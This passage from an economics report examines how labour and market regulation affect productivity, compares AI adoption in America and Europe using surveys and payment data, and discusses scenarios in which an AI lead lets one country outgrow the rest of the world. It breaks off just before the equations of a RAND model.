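A rule that keeps newcomers out removes the pressure on established firms to adopt new technology, as it did for the accountants in the first section. It can also harm firms in other industries. If a country shields its lawyers, hauliers and power companies from competition, a furniture maker with plenty of rivals still pays too much for legal work, deliveries and electricity, and may wait longer for all three to improve. Economists call such suppliers upstream industries.

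Dismissal law mainly discourages risky projects. Suppose a firm can spend $300,000 on trying out a new technology with ten new staff, with a one in four chance of earning $2 million and otherwise nothing. The attempt brings in $500,000 on average, so it is worth making. But if dismissing the ten people after a failure costs $40,000 each, the firm would pay $400,000 three times out of four, or $300,000 on average. The attempt would then lose $100,000 on average, and the firm would do better to keep its old methods. The law costs almost nothing to a firm that already knows whom it needs, so it most discourages the adoption of technologies that nobody yet knows how to use.

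From the 1970s, judges in some American states made it easier for workers to sue over unfair dismissal, which created something close to an experiment. *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (Autor, Kerr and Kugler, 2007) compared factories in states with and without these rulings. After the rulings, workers moved between jobs less, fewer firms started up and total factor productivity fell. Employment also grew strongly, which the theory doesn't predict, so the paper calls its findings tentative.

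Economists have studied rules that depend on firm size most closely in France, where many labour obligations began at 50 employees. A firm that hired its fiftieth worker had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Firms faced these added costs only if they grew to that size, and far more French firms stopped at 49 employees than one would expect by chance.

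Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated the cost of the rules from how many firms stayed just below the threshold and how much they would otherwise have grown. They put the burden at the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. By keeping good firms small and raising the cost of employment, the rules lowered national output by about 3.4%, or by 1.3% if wages could fall freely to absorb the burden. Workers lost most, and small firms gained because their larger rivals were held back.

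Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied how the same 50-employee threshold affected innovation. An invention is worth less to a firm of 48 people if using it means growing past 50 and coming under the rules. The share of firms that innovated dropped sharply just below the threshold, and when demand for their products rose, these firms responded with fewer innovations than firms of other sizes. They estimate that the rules reduced French innovation by 5.7%.

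These studies give stronger evidence of cause than comparisons between countries, because firms with 49 and 50 employees operate under the same government, in the same economy and in the same year. Their estimates of the national loss are less certain, because they come from models that extend the behaviour of firms near the 50-employee threshold to the whole economy, and because some firms may have reported 49 employees while employing more. A loss of 1% to 3% is large for one set of rules but small compared with the gap of about 20% in output per hour between the euro area and the United States.

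### A test of 106 policies

The Productivity Institute, a British research organisation, published a much broader test, *Are pro-productivity policies effective?*, in August 2026. Jona-Lasinio, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026) collected 106 indicators of national policy for 21 advanced economies between 2003 and 2018. Many of these overlap, as school scores in reading and mathematics do, so they statistically merged related indicators into a single score for each of 16 policy areas.

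They then compared industries within each country, using 14 industries in 18 of the countries, because a simple comparison of strict and lax countries would mix up the effect of the policy with other differences between countries. If rigid labour law lowers productivity, it should do the most harm in industries where people change jobs often, so they tested whether those industries trail the others by more in countries with rigid laws. They ran six versions of the test, three for labour productivity and three for TFP.

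| Policy area | Association with productivity |
|---|---|
| Rules limiting competition in energy, transport, communications, retail and professional services | Lower in all six versions |
| Rigid labour market rules | Lower in all six |
| Restrictions on foreign investment | Lower in all six |
| Skills and education | Higher in all six |
| Well-functioning financial markets | Higher in all six |
| Difficulty of starting a business | No link in two, higher productivity in four |
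| Difficulty of closing a business | No link in three, higher productivity in three |
| Slow or costly enforcement of contracts | No link in any |

The results for starting a business run against expectations. Jona-Lasinio and colleagues suggest that high entry costs may let only the strongest firms in, which would raise average productivity, but they have no good explanation for the similar result on closing a business and regard both as unreliable. The way they measured entry costs may also explain part of the result. Their score counts the days, fees and forms needed to register a company. Rules that stop a registered company from competing, such as a professional licence, fall under the limits on competition in the first row, which have one of the study's strongest links to lower productivity.

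They calculated what each country would gain by matching the best performer in every area at once. The gains range from about 10% to 50% of productivity. They are largest in South Korea, Estonia, Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Slovenia, and also sizeable in Italy and Japan. More competition among upstream suppliers would bring the largest gains, followed by more flexible labour markets. These figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because the calculation treats the associations as causes, adds them together and assumes that a country could change everything immediately and without political resistance.

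Britain's record shows the limits of this benchmarking exercise. In 2018 it had the best regulation scores for energy and transport, the two areas in which other countries were supposed to copy it. Yet its productivity had barely grown for a decade, and it had lost ground to the United States.

Policy explained only a small part of the differences in productivity. Most came from how far an industry started behind the leader, how much capital it used, and fixed characteristics of each country and industry, which Jona-Lasinio and colleagues attribute to geography, history and economic structure.

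The share that the study attributes to policy probably understates the effect of institutions in general. The method treats anything that stayed constant in a country for 15 years as a fixed characteristic, and many institutions change more slowly than that. If Italian firms preferred loyal managers throughout the period, the method would attribute the whole effect to history. It would do the same with a bad law that never changed, and it leaves out any harm that a law does equally to all industries. The study therefore measures the effect of policy differences that changed within those years or affected some industries more than others.

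Its coverage is also narrow for questions about AI. Eleven of the 14 industries are in manufacturing, and the other three are publishing and broadcasting, telecommunications, and IT services. Shops and professional firms appear only as suppliers to these industries. Hospitals and builders, which Dourado expects rules to constrain most, are missing.

### Whether the rules cause the harm

Strict rules might be a result of low productivity rather than its cause, because industries in decline ask governments for protection. Jona-Lasinio and colleagues accept that this could affect their estimates. They compare today's productivity with the previous year's policies and control for anything that affects a whole country in a given year. This accounts for governments that tighten rules during a slump, but not for a single weak industry that lobbies for favours. Without such adjustments, several of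 the links they find between policy and productivity change sign.

The French threshold is the best evidence against the objection. Parliament didn't set it at 50 employees because firms of that size were unproductive, and a firm can't lobby to be moved across it. The American court rulings are good evidence for a similar reason, although the unexplained rise in employment suggests that the states where judges made them may have been changing in other ways.

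Other evidence suggests that strict rules needn't stop firms from using technology well. Pellegrino and Zingales found no effect of labour law on Italy's slowdown. In Bloom and colleagues' survey, German firms ranked second to American ones for people management despite heavily regulated labour markets, perhaps because their workforces are skilled and few of the firms are run by eldest sons. American subsidiaries in Europe used their own methods under the same laws as other firms.

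These findings fit together if labour law makes reorganising more expensive but not impossible. Well-run firms reorganise anyway, as the German and American ones did, while badly run firms have one more reason not to. If so, changing the law would help least where management is weakest, because a firm whose owner prefers loyalty to talent won't reorganise just because dismissal has become cheaper. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

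The other half of the objection is that rules have benefits. The French estimates include the output lost to the 50-employee threshold but not the value of the accidents that a safety committee prevents or the say that a works council gives to staff. That value could be large enough to justify the rules, though it would have to outweigh the losses, most of which fell on workers. Some rules may not lower productivity at all. Jona-Lasinio and colleagues found that strict limits on emissions were associated with higher productivity in the industries they affected most, although a productive country may also find it easier to adopt strict limits.

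When a rule serves a useful purpose, a country can sometimes achieve that purpose in a way that interferes less with new technology. Dismissal law, for example, protects people from losing their income when their employer no longer needs them. Denmark and Sweden rely more on income support and help with finding a new job, and both are among the most productive economies in the Productivity Institute's sample. Firms there can change what their staff do without each dismissal causing severe hardship. Taxpayers have to finance that support, and a country whose government collects little tax, or whose citizens don't trust it to pay out, may have no substitute for its dismissal law.

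## How unevenly AI has spread so far, and why

Rich countries got access to AI at nearly the same time and price. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month in the United States and about €20 plus tax in Europe, and the basic version is free in both. Earlier technologies often arrived late in follower countries and then were used less there. Late arrival is now a minor problem in Europe, so any gap in use must come mostly from the people and firms using AI, or from the rules they work under.

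### Use at work in seven countries

Bick and colleagues made the most careful transatlantic comparison, asking the same questions of workers in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. They surveyed about 5,000 people per country in May and June 2025 and about 3,000 in January and February 2026. Respondents came from a commercial online panel, which could attract people who like technology. But the researchers weighted the answers to match each country's workforce, and earlier American rounds of the survey agreed closely with official figures on jobs, hours and earnings.

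In early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their job, compared with 32% in six European countries. Britain came closest to America at 36%, and Italy was lowest at 26%. Use had also grown fastest in America, rising 3.6 percentage points in about eight months, while it rose by about one point or less in Germany, France and Italy.

The gap in hours is much larger, because America has more users and they also use AI for longer. Americans spent 5.2% of their working hours using AI, or about two hours in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users. That is roughly double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands, and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy.

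Firms show a similar gap. In early 2025, 7% of American firms and 4% of firms in the European Union (EU) used AI to produce goods or services. The EU figure for AI use of any kind was 20%, up from 8% in 2021. The US Census Bureau did not ask about other uses until November 2025, so Bick and colleagues estimated the American figure for any use from the relationship between the two measures in Europe, and got 34%. When the bureau did ask, 17% of American firms reported using AI.

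Much of that difference probably comes from the questionnaires. The European one lists eight specific technologies and goes to whoever runs the firm's computing, while the American one has a single general question and doesn't specify who should answer. Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives found far more use than either of the other surveys. In it, 78% of firms in America and 65% in Germany reported using AI, while the official European survey found 26% in Germany. Large firms are overrepresented in the executive survey, at least in America, and the executives answered questions about their own use of AI first, which may have influenced their answers about the firm.

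AI use varies more within Europe than between Europe and America. More than 35% of firms in Denmark, Finland and Sweden used AI for some purpose in 2025, but fewer than 10% did in Greece, Romania, Bulgaria and Poland. The standard deviation between countries doubled from 4.9 to 10.0 percentage points between 2021 and 2025, which Bick and colleagues describe as the early leaders pulling further ahead. But average use rose two and a half times over the same period, so the gaps shrank slightly relative to the average. Early in the spread of any technology, gaps in percentage points tend to widen simply because the leaders reach the phase of rapid growth first.

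### Surveys that disagree about Europe

Other surveys put AI use at work in Europe between 12% and 52%. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) estimates 12% from interviews in 2024. It also cites a survey in which 30% of EU workers had used "AI-powered tools" at least once in a year, a term that could include much more than chatbots.

The highest figure comes from the ECB, which surveys about 20,000 people a month in 11 euro-area countries. The share of workers using AI on the job rose from 26% in 2024 to 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026 (Cyprus Mail, *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study*, 2026). In a later round, 44% of employed people used AI at least weekly and 18% daily (Business Quarter, *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%*, 2026). Meyer (2026) reported these last two figures in the ECB post *AI, jobs and prices*, and describes weekly use in the euro area as on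 a par with America's.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Bick and colleagues, who found almost no growth in the three largest euro-area economies between mid-2025 and early 2026. The ECB covers more countries, and the weekly figure dates from August 2026, so Europe may have caught up somewhat over the summer. But the estimates for Europe differ from one another by far more than the 11-point gap between Europe and America in Bick and colleagues' data, so a European figure from one questionnaire can't be safely compared with an American figure from another. Bick and colleagues asked the same question in every country in the same weeks, so their data are the best evidence of an American lead in early 2026, though they can't show whether the lead has lasted.

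### What customers pay

Data from Stripe, an online payments company, give a more optimistic picture of Europe. *Europe vs the US* (Rama, 2026), an October post on Stripe's economics blog, tracks payments for 34 popular consumer AI tools since the launch of ChatGPT. The share of people paying for them in the EU is about 60% of the American share, while Britain's is almost the same as America's. Europeans who pay spend at least as much as Americans, although Rama acknowledges that they may be unusually keen early adopters. Rama concludes that for consumers and businesses, the differences between Europe and America disappear almost entirely.

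The 60% figure fits that conclusion poorly. Rama correctly describes the gap as only a few percentage points, but it is that small because few people anywhere pay for AI. The gap is proportionally larger than the one among workers, since Europe's rate of AI use at work is about 74% of America's.

| What the researchers measured | United States | Europe | Europe as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
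| Workers using generative AI for their job, early 2026 | 43% | 32% | 74% |
| Working hours spent using AI, early 2026 | 5.2% | not averaged | from under a third to about half |
| Firms using AI in production, early 2025 | 7% | 4% | 57% |
| Working hours saved by AI | 2.3% | 1.4% | 61% |
| Consumers paying for AI tools, EU only | – | – | about 60% |
| Spending per paying customer | – | – | 100% or slightly more |

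On most of these measures, Europe is at 55% to 75% of the American level. The two exceptions, hours and spending per customer, measure different aspects of intensity. Hours cover everybody, so they reflect both Europe's smaller number of users and the shorter time each one spends. Spending per customer leaves out everyone who uses a free tool, and a subscription costs the same however often it is used.

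Unlike surveys, payment records don't depend on people's memory or on what they think counts as AI. But Stripe can't see a licence that an employer buys through another company's billing system, and a personal subscription is weak evidence of whether an office has reorganised its work. Stripe also earns money when AI companies sell more, and it wants European ones as customers, so it has a commercial interest in a favourable account of the European market. Even so, its figures show that American companies building products on other firms' models take in about seven times as much revenue through Stripe as those in the EU, or five times after adjusting for the size of the two economies.

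### Poorer countries

The gap between rich and poor countries is much wider than the one across the Atlantic. More than half of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore use AI tools, compared with fewer than 10% in many lower-income economies, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Neither of the two leading countries is home to the companies that make the most capable models, so a country evidently doesn't have to build such models to use AI widely.

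The fivefold gap in AI users can't be compared directly with the gap in internet use, which is about half as intensive in the typical non-Western country as in the West. Comin and Mestieri adjusted for differences in income, but the AI figures are raw counts. A country with fewer office workers, less reliable electricity and less money would have fewer AI users even if its firms and laws were like Singapore's. The counts also include people who use AI only occasionally, so they may understate the gap in hours of use, which in Europe was much wider than the gap in users.

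In Europe's official survey of firms, which used the same questions in countries as different as Denmark and Turkey, richer countries generally had more firms using AI. Poland ranks near the bottom for AI use, even though its productivity has grown fast since 1995. Polish firms achieved that growth by other means, so low use of AI isn't yet a sign that an economy is failing to grow. It would matter more if ordinary firms came to need AI as much as they need electricity.

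### The mix of workers and firms

Some countries have more of the kinds of workers who are more likely to use AI in any country. In the seven countries Bick and colleagues surveyed, university graduates were on average 25 percentage points more likely to use AI at work than non-graduates, and workers aged 45 or under were 14 points more likely than older ones. Men were only 4 points more likely than women. In every country, more than half of people in computing and mathematical jobs used AI at work, compared with fewer than 27% of those in personal services.

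To see how much of the gap such differences explain, the researchers split it in two:

gap = effect of a different mix + difference in use between similar workers

Suppose half of Americans work in offices and 60% of those use AI, while 20% of other workers do. The national rate is 40%. In another country, only 30% of people work in offices. If its office workers and other workers used AI at the same rates as Americans, the national rate would be 32%, so the difference in jobs would lower the rate by 8 points. If the actual rate is 26%, the other 6 points come from people in the same kind of job being less likely to use AI.

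The rate of AI use was on average 10.9 percentage points higher in America than in the six European countries. Differences in the mix of workers and workplaces accounted for 6.1 points of this gap, or about 55%. Industry, occupation and workplace size made up two thirds of that part, and age, education and sex the rest. The researchers calculate that with America's mix, Sweden would use AI at nearly the same rate as America, while Britain would use it even less than it does now, because its own mix favours AI more.

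Frictions can still cause a gap in AI use that comes from the mix of workplaces. In America, 53% of people in workplaces with more than 250 employees use AI, compared with 26% in those with fewer than ten. America's smallest workplaces don't use AI more than Europe's, so its whole lead comes from larger ones. If size thresholds and scarce finance keep European firms small, as van Ark argues, they also lower AI use, even though the calculation attributes the loss to workplace size. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a study for the European chambers of commerce, finds that small and medium-sized firms are behind in every country it covers. The chambers represent such firms and want more support for them, but the official surveys show the same pattern.

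### Managers who encourage AI

Just under half of the gap, 4.8 points, remains between workers who are similar in all these respects. Bick and colleagues looked to management to explain this remainder, because it had accounted for much of Europe's trouble with computers.

Across eight European countries, the share of firms using AI is higher where interviewers gave manufacturers better management scores a decade earlier, with a correlation of 0.81. Eight countries are too few to prove much, so the researchers also asked workers whether their employer rewards good performance, promotes people for performance rather than length of service, and acts when someone consistently performs badly. Workers whose employer scored one standard deviation higher on these questions were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI.

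The link between good management and AI use seems to come from what employers do about AI specifically. Among workers who had received neither AI tools nor training from their employer, 47% used AI if the employer encouraged it and 10% if it didn't. Supplying tools without encouragement or training raised the share from 10% to only 21%. Once the researchers accounted for tools and encouragement, neither training nor the management score made a difference. So performance pay alone doesn't seem to lead staff to seek out AI. Well-managed firms use more AI because they more often encourage staff to use it and pay for the tools.

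In America, 42% of employees receive both encouragement to use AI and the tools to do so, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy. When Bick and colleagues added encouragement to their calculation, they could account for more than 95% of the gap in AI use between America and five of the six European countries, and 67% of the gap with Britain.

Bick and colleagues say that this evidence is correlational, and that good management and the promotion of AI might both come from some underlying trait of the firm. Encouragement may also follow use, for example when a manager notices that half the team already uses ChatGPT and sends an email approving it. Firms have more reason to encourage AI where it helps most, and people who use it every day are more likely to remember their boss recommending it.

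Mert Demirer, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a further difficulty at the paper's launch. Firms had to decide to buy steam engines, but staff can adopt AI by themselves. Some did the same with personal computers in the early 1980s, smuggling them into the office and claiming them on expenses as "paperweights and office supplies". Demirer (2026) points out in *Discussion of “Mind the Gap”* that private use of AI is also higher in America, at 61%, than in the European countries, at 43% to 55%. Employers can't directly explain this gap in use at home.

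People's private use of AI might instead explain part of their use at work. Countries where more people use AI privately also have more people who use it for their jobs, with a correlation of 0.91. But private use is 11% to 41% higher in the United States than in the European countries, while use at work is 18% to 68% higher, so something about European workplaces also seems to hold people back. Demirer doubts that culture is the cause, because opinion surveys find Americans about as distrustful of AI as Europeans are.

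European workers who don't use AI mostly cite reasons other than lack of permission. In the ECB's survey, about a third of them considered it irrelevant to their tasks, and 41% had no interest in using it. Among managers who don't use AI, 34% had no interest. Other workers lacked tools from their employer or doubted AI's accuracy. Managers who have no interest in AI are unlikely to encourage their staff to use it.

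### Rules aimed at AI

None of the calculations above includes a measure of regulation. Christine Lagarde, the president of the ECB, has warned that AI will spread more slowly in Europe if energy stays expensive, rules stay fragmented and capital markets fail to integrate (Eunews, 2025). This is plausible, but it is a prediction, and it does not separate the effect of rules from the effects of energy prices and capital markets.

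The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, took effect in August 2024, but its obligations apply in stages. The rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or approving loans, were not due to apply before August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. They therefore can't have directly caused the gap that Bick and colleagues measured in 2025 and early 2026. Firms might have held back in anticipation, especially in banking and recruitment, but the researchers behind these studies didn't ask them.

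**Data protection.** The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018, has had much longer to affect firms. Demirer reports that, in a study of cloud computing with colleagues, European firms' use of information technology fell by 20% relative to American firms' after the law took effect. Of all the evidence, this comes closest to isolating the effect of a law, because it compares the same two groups before and after a rule changed. But the study covers storage and computing in general. The effect on AI could be larger, because AI tools are most useful when firms feed them their own records, or smaller, because much of today's use is drafting emails. Demirer also says that regulation delayed most AI product features in Europe, but does not estimate the economic effect of the delays.

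Data protection could also encourage some people to use AI. In the ECB's survey, the biggest obstacles to wider use were gaps in skills and knowledge, and worries about privacy and security. Meyer and his co-authors argue that clear rules on data and accountability could strengthen confidence, provided the safeguards don't needlessly slow investment. Business Quarter reports that Europeans who feel AI threatens employment support regulating it more strongly, so demand for rules may grow as AI use does.

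Driverless taxis can't legally carry passengers until somebody approves them, so the lack of a permit can block the technology completely. Demirer dates commercial service in the United States to 2020 and Germany's authorisation of such taxis to 2025. German regulators may be responsible for some of that five-year gap. The rest may reflect where the technology was developed, since a company that develops its cars in Arizona and California will probably launch there first. He lists similar delays for video streaming, which needed nothing like a road permit but reached Europe five years after its American launch, and for barcode scanners in shops, which came four to six years late.

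**Licensed professions.** The effect of a licence depends on whose work AI speeds up. At Harbour, the accounting firm from the first section, AI sped up the drafting but not the licensed accountants' checks. Bick and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which AI roughly doubled the number of scans each of them handled in a month, without raising processing times or deaths. There AI helped the licence-holders, and the licence did not stop output from growing. Licensing should therefore hold back output least where AI makes the licensed person faster, and most where it could replace that person. Adoption surveys can't measure the lost output in the second case, because a lawyer who uses AI and a lawyer whom AI could have replaced both count as users.

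The differences within Europe give a rough check on how much EU-wide rules matter. Denmark, Sweden, Greece and Romania all have the same AI Act and GDPR, but the share of their firms using AI ranges from under 10% to over 35%. Those laws can't explain why Greece is so far behind Sweden, although national regulators may enforce them differently. The laws could still be holding back all four countries equally.

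Britain, which is outside the AI Act but kept its own version of the GDPR, has the highest use of AI at work of the six European countries, and its people pay for consumer AI as often as Americans do. This is only weak evidence that the Act slows adoption, because the Act's main parts had not begun to apply. Britain also has a mix of jobs that favours AI and shares a language with the companies that make most of the popular tools.

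None of these studies separates the effect of rules on AI from that of management and industry mix. The calculation that makes the gap disappear may even hide the effect of rules. A legal department worried about fines would discourage staff from using ChatGPT, and Bick and colleagues' method would count this as a lack of encouragement. Economists could test this by repeating for AI the study that Bloom and colleagues did of computers in American-owned workplaces in Europe. If American companies' European offices use AI much less than their offices at home for the same jobs, then location matters, and rules are a leading possible cause. If they use it just as much, European management explains the gap.

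### From hours saved to output

Differences in use affect national income only if using AI raises output. Bick and colleagues asked AI users how many extra hours they would have needed in the previous week to do the same work without it. They counted answers of less than an hour as zero and answers of more than four hours as five. The average for a country is then:

hours saved by all workers = share who used AI that week × share of hours those users saved

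In America, the 37.1% of workers who had used AI that week saved an average of 6.1% of their hours, or 2.3% of all hours worked. The equivalent share averages 1.4% across the six European countries, from 1.0% in France to 1.8% in Britain. If workers turned all the time they saved into extra output, AI would have raised productivity by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points more in America than in these countries.

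These estimates rely on people's guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI. Bick and colleagues compare them with experiments, which found gains averaging 31% on the tasks tested. Their respondents saved about 0.6 hours for each hour they spent using AI, which they consider broadly consistent with the experiments, although the two figures measure different things. The ECB's survey implies much larger savings. Its median user saved three hours a week, or 7.7% of working time, and the ECB economists multiply this by the 48.8% of workers who use AI and save time with it to get about 3.8% of all hours. The gap between the two estimates for Europe, 1.4% from Bick and colleagues and 3.8% from the ECB, is therefore larger than the gap between Bick and colleagues' estimates for Europe and America.

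The ECB economists stress that saved time becomes productivity only if people spend it on more work and employers can use the extra capacity. A clerk who finishes a report at three o'clock instead of five may start another or go home early, and only the additional report would count in national statistics. This could explain why most of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey had seen no effect on productivity, even though many of their staff may well have saved an hour or two.

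Bick and colleagues therefore also looked for an effect of AI in official productivity statistics. They compared ten industries in 29 European countries to see whether output per worker had grown faster where more firms used AI in 2025. They allowed for the average growth of each country and each industry, so that a boom across the Polish economy, or in computing everywhere, would not count as an effect of AI.

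Industries where AI use was 10 percentage points higher had 2 to 5 percentage points more total productivity growth, both from 2019 to 2024 and from 2022 to 2024. The same industries had no such advantage from 2015 to 2019, before most of these tools existed, which makes it less likely that they had always grown faster. When energy and water companies, whose output is volatile, are left out, the 2019 to 2024 result weakens and can no longer be distinguished from chance, but the 2022 to 2024 result holds up.

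In American industries where the share of workers using AI was ten percentage points higher, growth relative to the industry's pre-pandemic trend was 2.9 points higher from late 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, and 3.7 points higher from late 2019. If the same relationship applied to the 11-point gap in use between America and Europe, AI would have put America ahead by about 3.2 points since 2022, or 4.1 since 2019.

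Bick and colleagues warn that these links are not causal, and there are good reasons to think the links overstate AI's effect. The 3.2-point advantage is more than three times the 0.9 points that workers' reports of saved time would give. Profitable, fast-growing firms have more money to spend on AI, so growth may have caused some of the adoption. Some of the industries that use AI most, such as software, also sell it, so higher AI sales would raise their output even if their own staff didn't use it. Generative AI can hardly have affected growth between 2019 and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

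A study of euro-area firms found no statistically significant difference in productivity between those that used AI and those that didn't, except in technology industries (Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress*, 2026). Colajanni, however, finds a positive link between AI use and productivity in Europe. The link is strongest for image recognition and automating routine processes, which are older and more specialised uses than writing text. The benefits may so far be concentrated in the few industries and tasks where firms have built AI into production. Only 4% of European firms had done so in early 2025.

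### AI in the latest productivity figures

In 2025, the last complete year, output per hour was about 16% higher than in 2018 in the United States, 3% higher in the euro area and 1% higher in Britain, on the figures from van Ark given earlier. America therefore gained about 13% on the euro area in seven years. The estimates of AI's contribution differ widely:

| Evidence | What it implies for output per hour |
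|---|---|
| Executives' reports, Yotzov and colleagues | No effect at nine in ten firms over three years |
| ECB research on the euro area | About 0.35 points of extra growth a year |
| Workers' reports, Bick and colleagues | At most 2.3% in America and 1.4% in Europe so far |
| Industry comparison, Bick and colleagues | 3.2 points of extra American growth relative to Europe since 2022, or 4.1 since 2019 |

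If AI had the effect that workers' reports suggest, it would explain roughly a fifteenth of America's gain on the euro area since 2018. Even the industry comparison, which is probably too high, would explain only about a third. The effects are also small enough to be hidden by differences between estimates. Bick and colleagues put America's growth in output per hour between 1995 and 2025 at 85% in one version of their paper and 89% in their conference slides, a difference of about 2% of output.

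Building data centres can raise output per hour by adding capital, even if TFP doesn't change. Rama notes that America has more data-centre capacity than the next 14 countries combined, and that electricity costs more than twice as much in Europe. If data centres made a country's capital stock 3% larger than it would otherwise have been, and capital earned a third of income, output per hour would rise by about 1%, as much as the transatlantic gap in time saved, even if nobody used AI better. Some of that output would serve foreigners. For example, a German firm that rents computing power in Virginia adds to American GDP. The industry comparison can't separate this investment from better use of AI, because it measures output per worker without accounting for capital.

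The business cycle is a further complication, because strong demand lets the same staff sell more, which raises productivity even if technology hasn't changed. American demand was stronger than Europe's after the pandemic, and Europe suffered more from expensive energy. Bick and colleagues' European calculation removes effects that were equal across a whole country, but not shocks that hit some industries harder than others. The energy shock hurt factories, which use relatively little generative AI, more than consultancies, which use a lot. Their American calculation has a similar weakness, because an industry's trend before 2020 is a poor guide to how it would have recovered from a pandemic.

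Britain's figures are the hardest to reconcile with the view that AI use alone raises output. British workers reported that AI saved them 1.8% of their hours, the most of the six European countries. Had they turned that time into output, productivity would have risen by more than it actually has since 2018. Either much of the saved time did not become output, or workers overestimated it, or the rest of the economy was meanwhile getting less productive.

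## What frictions imply for the concentration of power

America's output per hour has gained about 13% on the euro area's since 2018. That makes Americans richer but gives them no control over Europe. Control would become a serious question if AI sped up growth so much that one country or company produced more than everyone else combined. Some researchers think this could happen without a war. Frictions could make such a lead more or less likely, depending on whom they slow down.

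### How one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson makes the case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative and tentative. He starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all or nearly all the economically valuable work people do. Today a country can invest its output in more machines but can't use it to make more workers. With AGI and capable robots it could, and the extra workers would produce more output to invest. Growth would become superexponential, meaning the growth rate would keep rising. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

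If every country grows at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson's charts instead use a formula in which a bigger economy grows faster:

output after *t* years = Y₀ / (1 − *k* × Y₀ × *t*)

Y₀ is the starting output and *k* sets the pace of growth. Suppose one economy starts at 30 units and another at 20, and *k* is 0.001, so they initially grow at 3% and 2% a year. The first economy is 1.5 times as large as the second at the start, 2.25 times after 20 years, 6 times after 30 years and about 51 times after 33 years. A few months later, the formula gives infinite output for the first economy, so real growth would have to level off before then.

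This treats each economy as if it didn't trade with the others. Countries that trade share in each other's growth, so the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. America produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

Davidson thinks America could pass that threshold by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take America's share to about 70%. (If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, America's share would be 73%.) America and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

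No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on companies in several countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. But a country that had more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half after it, and at the growth rates he considers, it would soon recover. A leading country could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

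### Whether copying could keep up

Davidson thinks the strongest objection is that other countries would copy the leader. Copying a technology is easier than discovering it, which is how Japan and China grew so much faster than America for decades. He doubts that secrecy would prevent this. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, the published results alone made similar systems much easier to build, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

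He also expects the leader's own companies to spread the technology. AI would supply plenty of thinking, but thinking is worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, most of which are outside America. American AI would therefore teach German workers in German factories to build better robots. If several AI companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the profit. The robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation there too.

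To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making their most profitable sales, and Chinese AI companies might take those customers. Davidson thinks it would take a large, well-coordinated effort. He considers it most likely if America and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. He also mentions the case of a small group that had seized power in a coup.

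Daniel Kokotajlo replied that copying happens at human speed. If AI made research and industry in the leading country run 100 times faster, German engineers who took apart an American robot would still need months to understand it, and by then it would be obsolete. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo also expects leaks to nearly stop, because spies recruit people, and an AI company run by AI would have hardly any people who know its secrets.

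Davidson answered that the copiers would have AI too. If AI made inventing 100 times faster, it should speed up copying at least as much, since a copier begins with a finished product to examine. Kokotajlo agreed that this would hold if every country had equally good AI, but he had in mind a period of months or years in which only one country had AI that good.

In the copying formula from the first section, the follower with light frictions settled at 80% of the leader's productivity. The follower stays at 80% if AI speeds up both the leader's growth and copying tenfold, but drops to 29% if AI speeds up only the leader's growth tenfold.

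Neither of them can settle this with past data, since no economy has ever grown that fast. By the end of the exchange, Davidson had listed what he thought their disagreement depended on: how far AI could improve itself before progress stalled, how fast robots and factories could multiply, how long the leading company would have the best AI to itself, and whether that company could take most of the profit from partners it needed. One such partner, ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, could refuse a bad offer and wait six months for the second-best AI company.

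Frictions matter most for how fast factories could multiply, because a factory needs land, electricity and permits even if a superhuman engineer designed it. If building one took two years, a country six months behind in AI, such as Germany, would have time to get nearly equal AI before the leader had turned its AI lead into an industrial lead.

A temporary lead could still have permanent effects. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever claimed the rest of the solar system's resources would control far more than anyone does today. Davidson points out that a country with 90% of world output might claim 90% of those resources and keep them after everyone else had caught up technologically. In that case, a friction that held followers back for only a few years could permanently deprive them of their share.

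### RAND's model of a lasting lead

Davidson argues mostly in words. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, turns the dispute into a model of two rival blocs. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that feeds on itself until rivals can no longer catch up by ordinary policy or competition. The model has four gaps between the leader and the follower:

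| Gap | What it measures | What widens it | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | How good each bloc's AI is | Experience from using AI widely, and perhaps AI that improves itself | Copying |
| Deployment | How much of the economy's work AI does | Better AI | Imitation, saturated markets, too few chips |
| Hardware | Chips, data centres and power supply | Investment paid for by higher income | Rivals building their own |
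| Capital | All other buildings and equipment | Investment that follows higher productivity | Wear and tear |

Leaving out the temporary head start with which the leader begins, the equations are:

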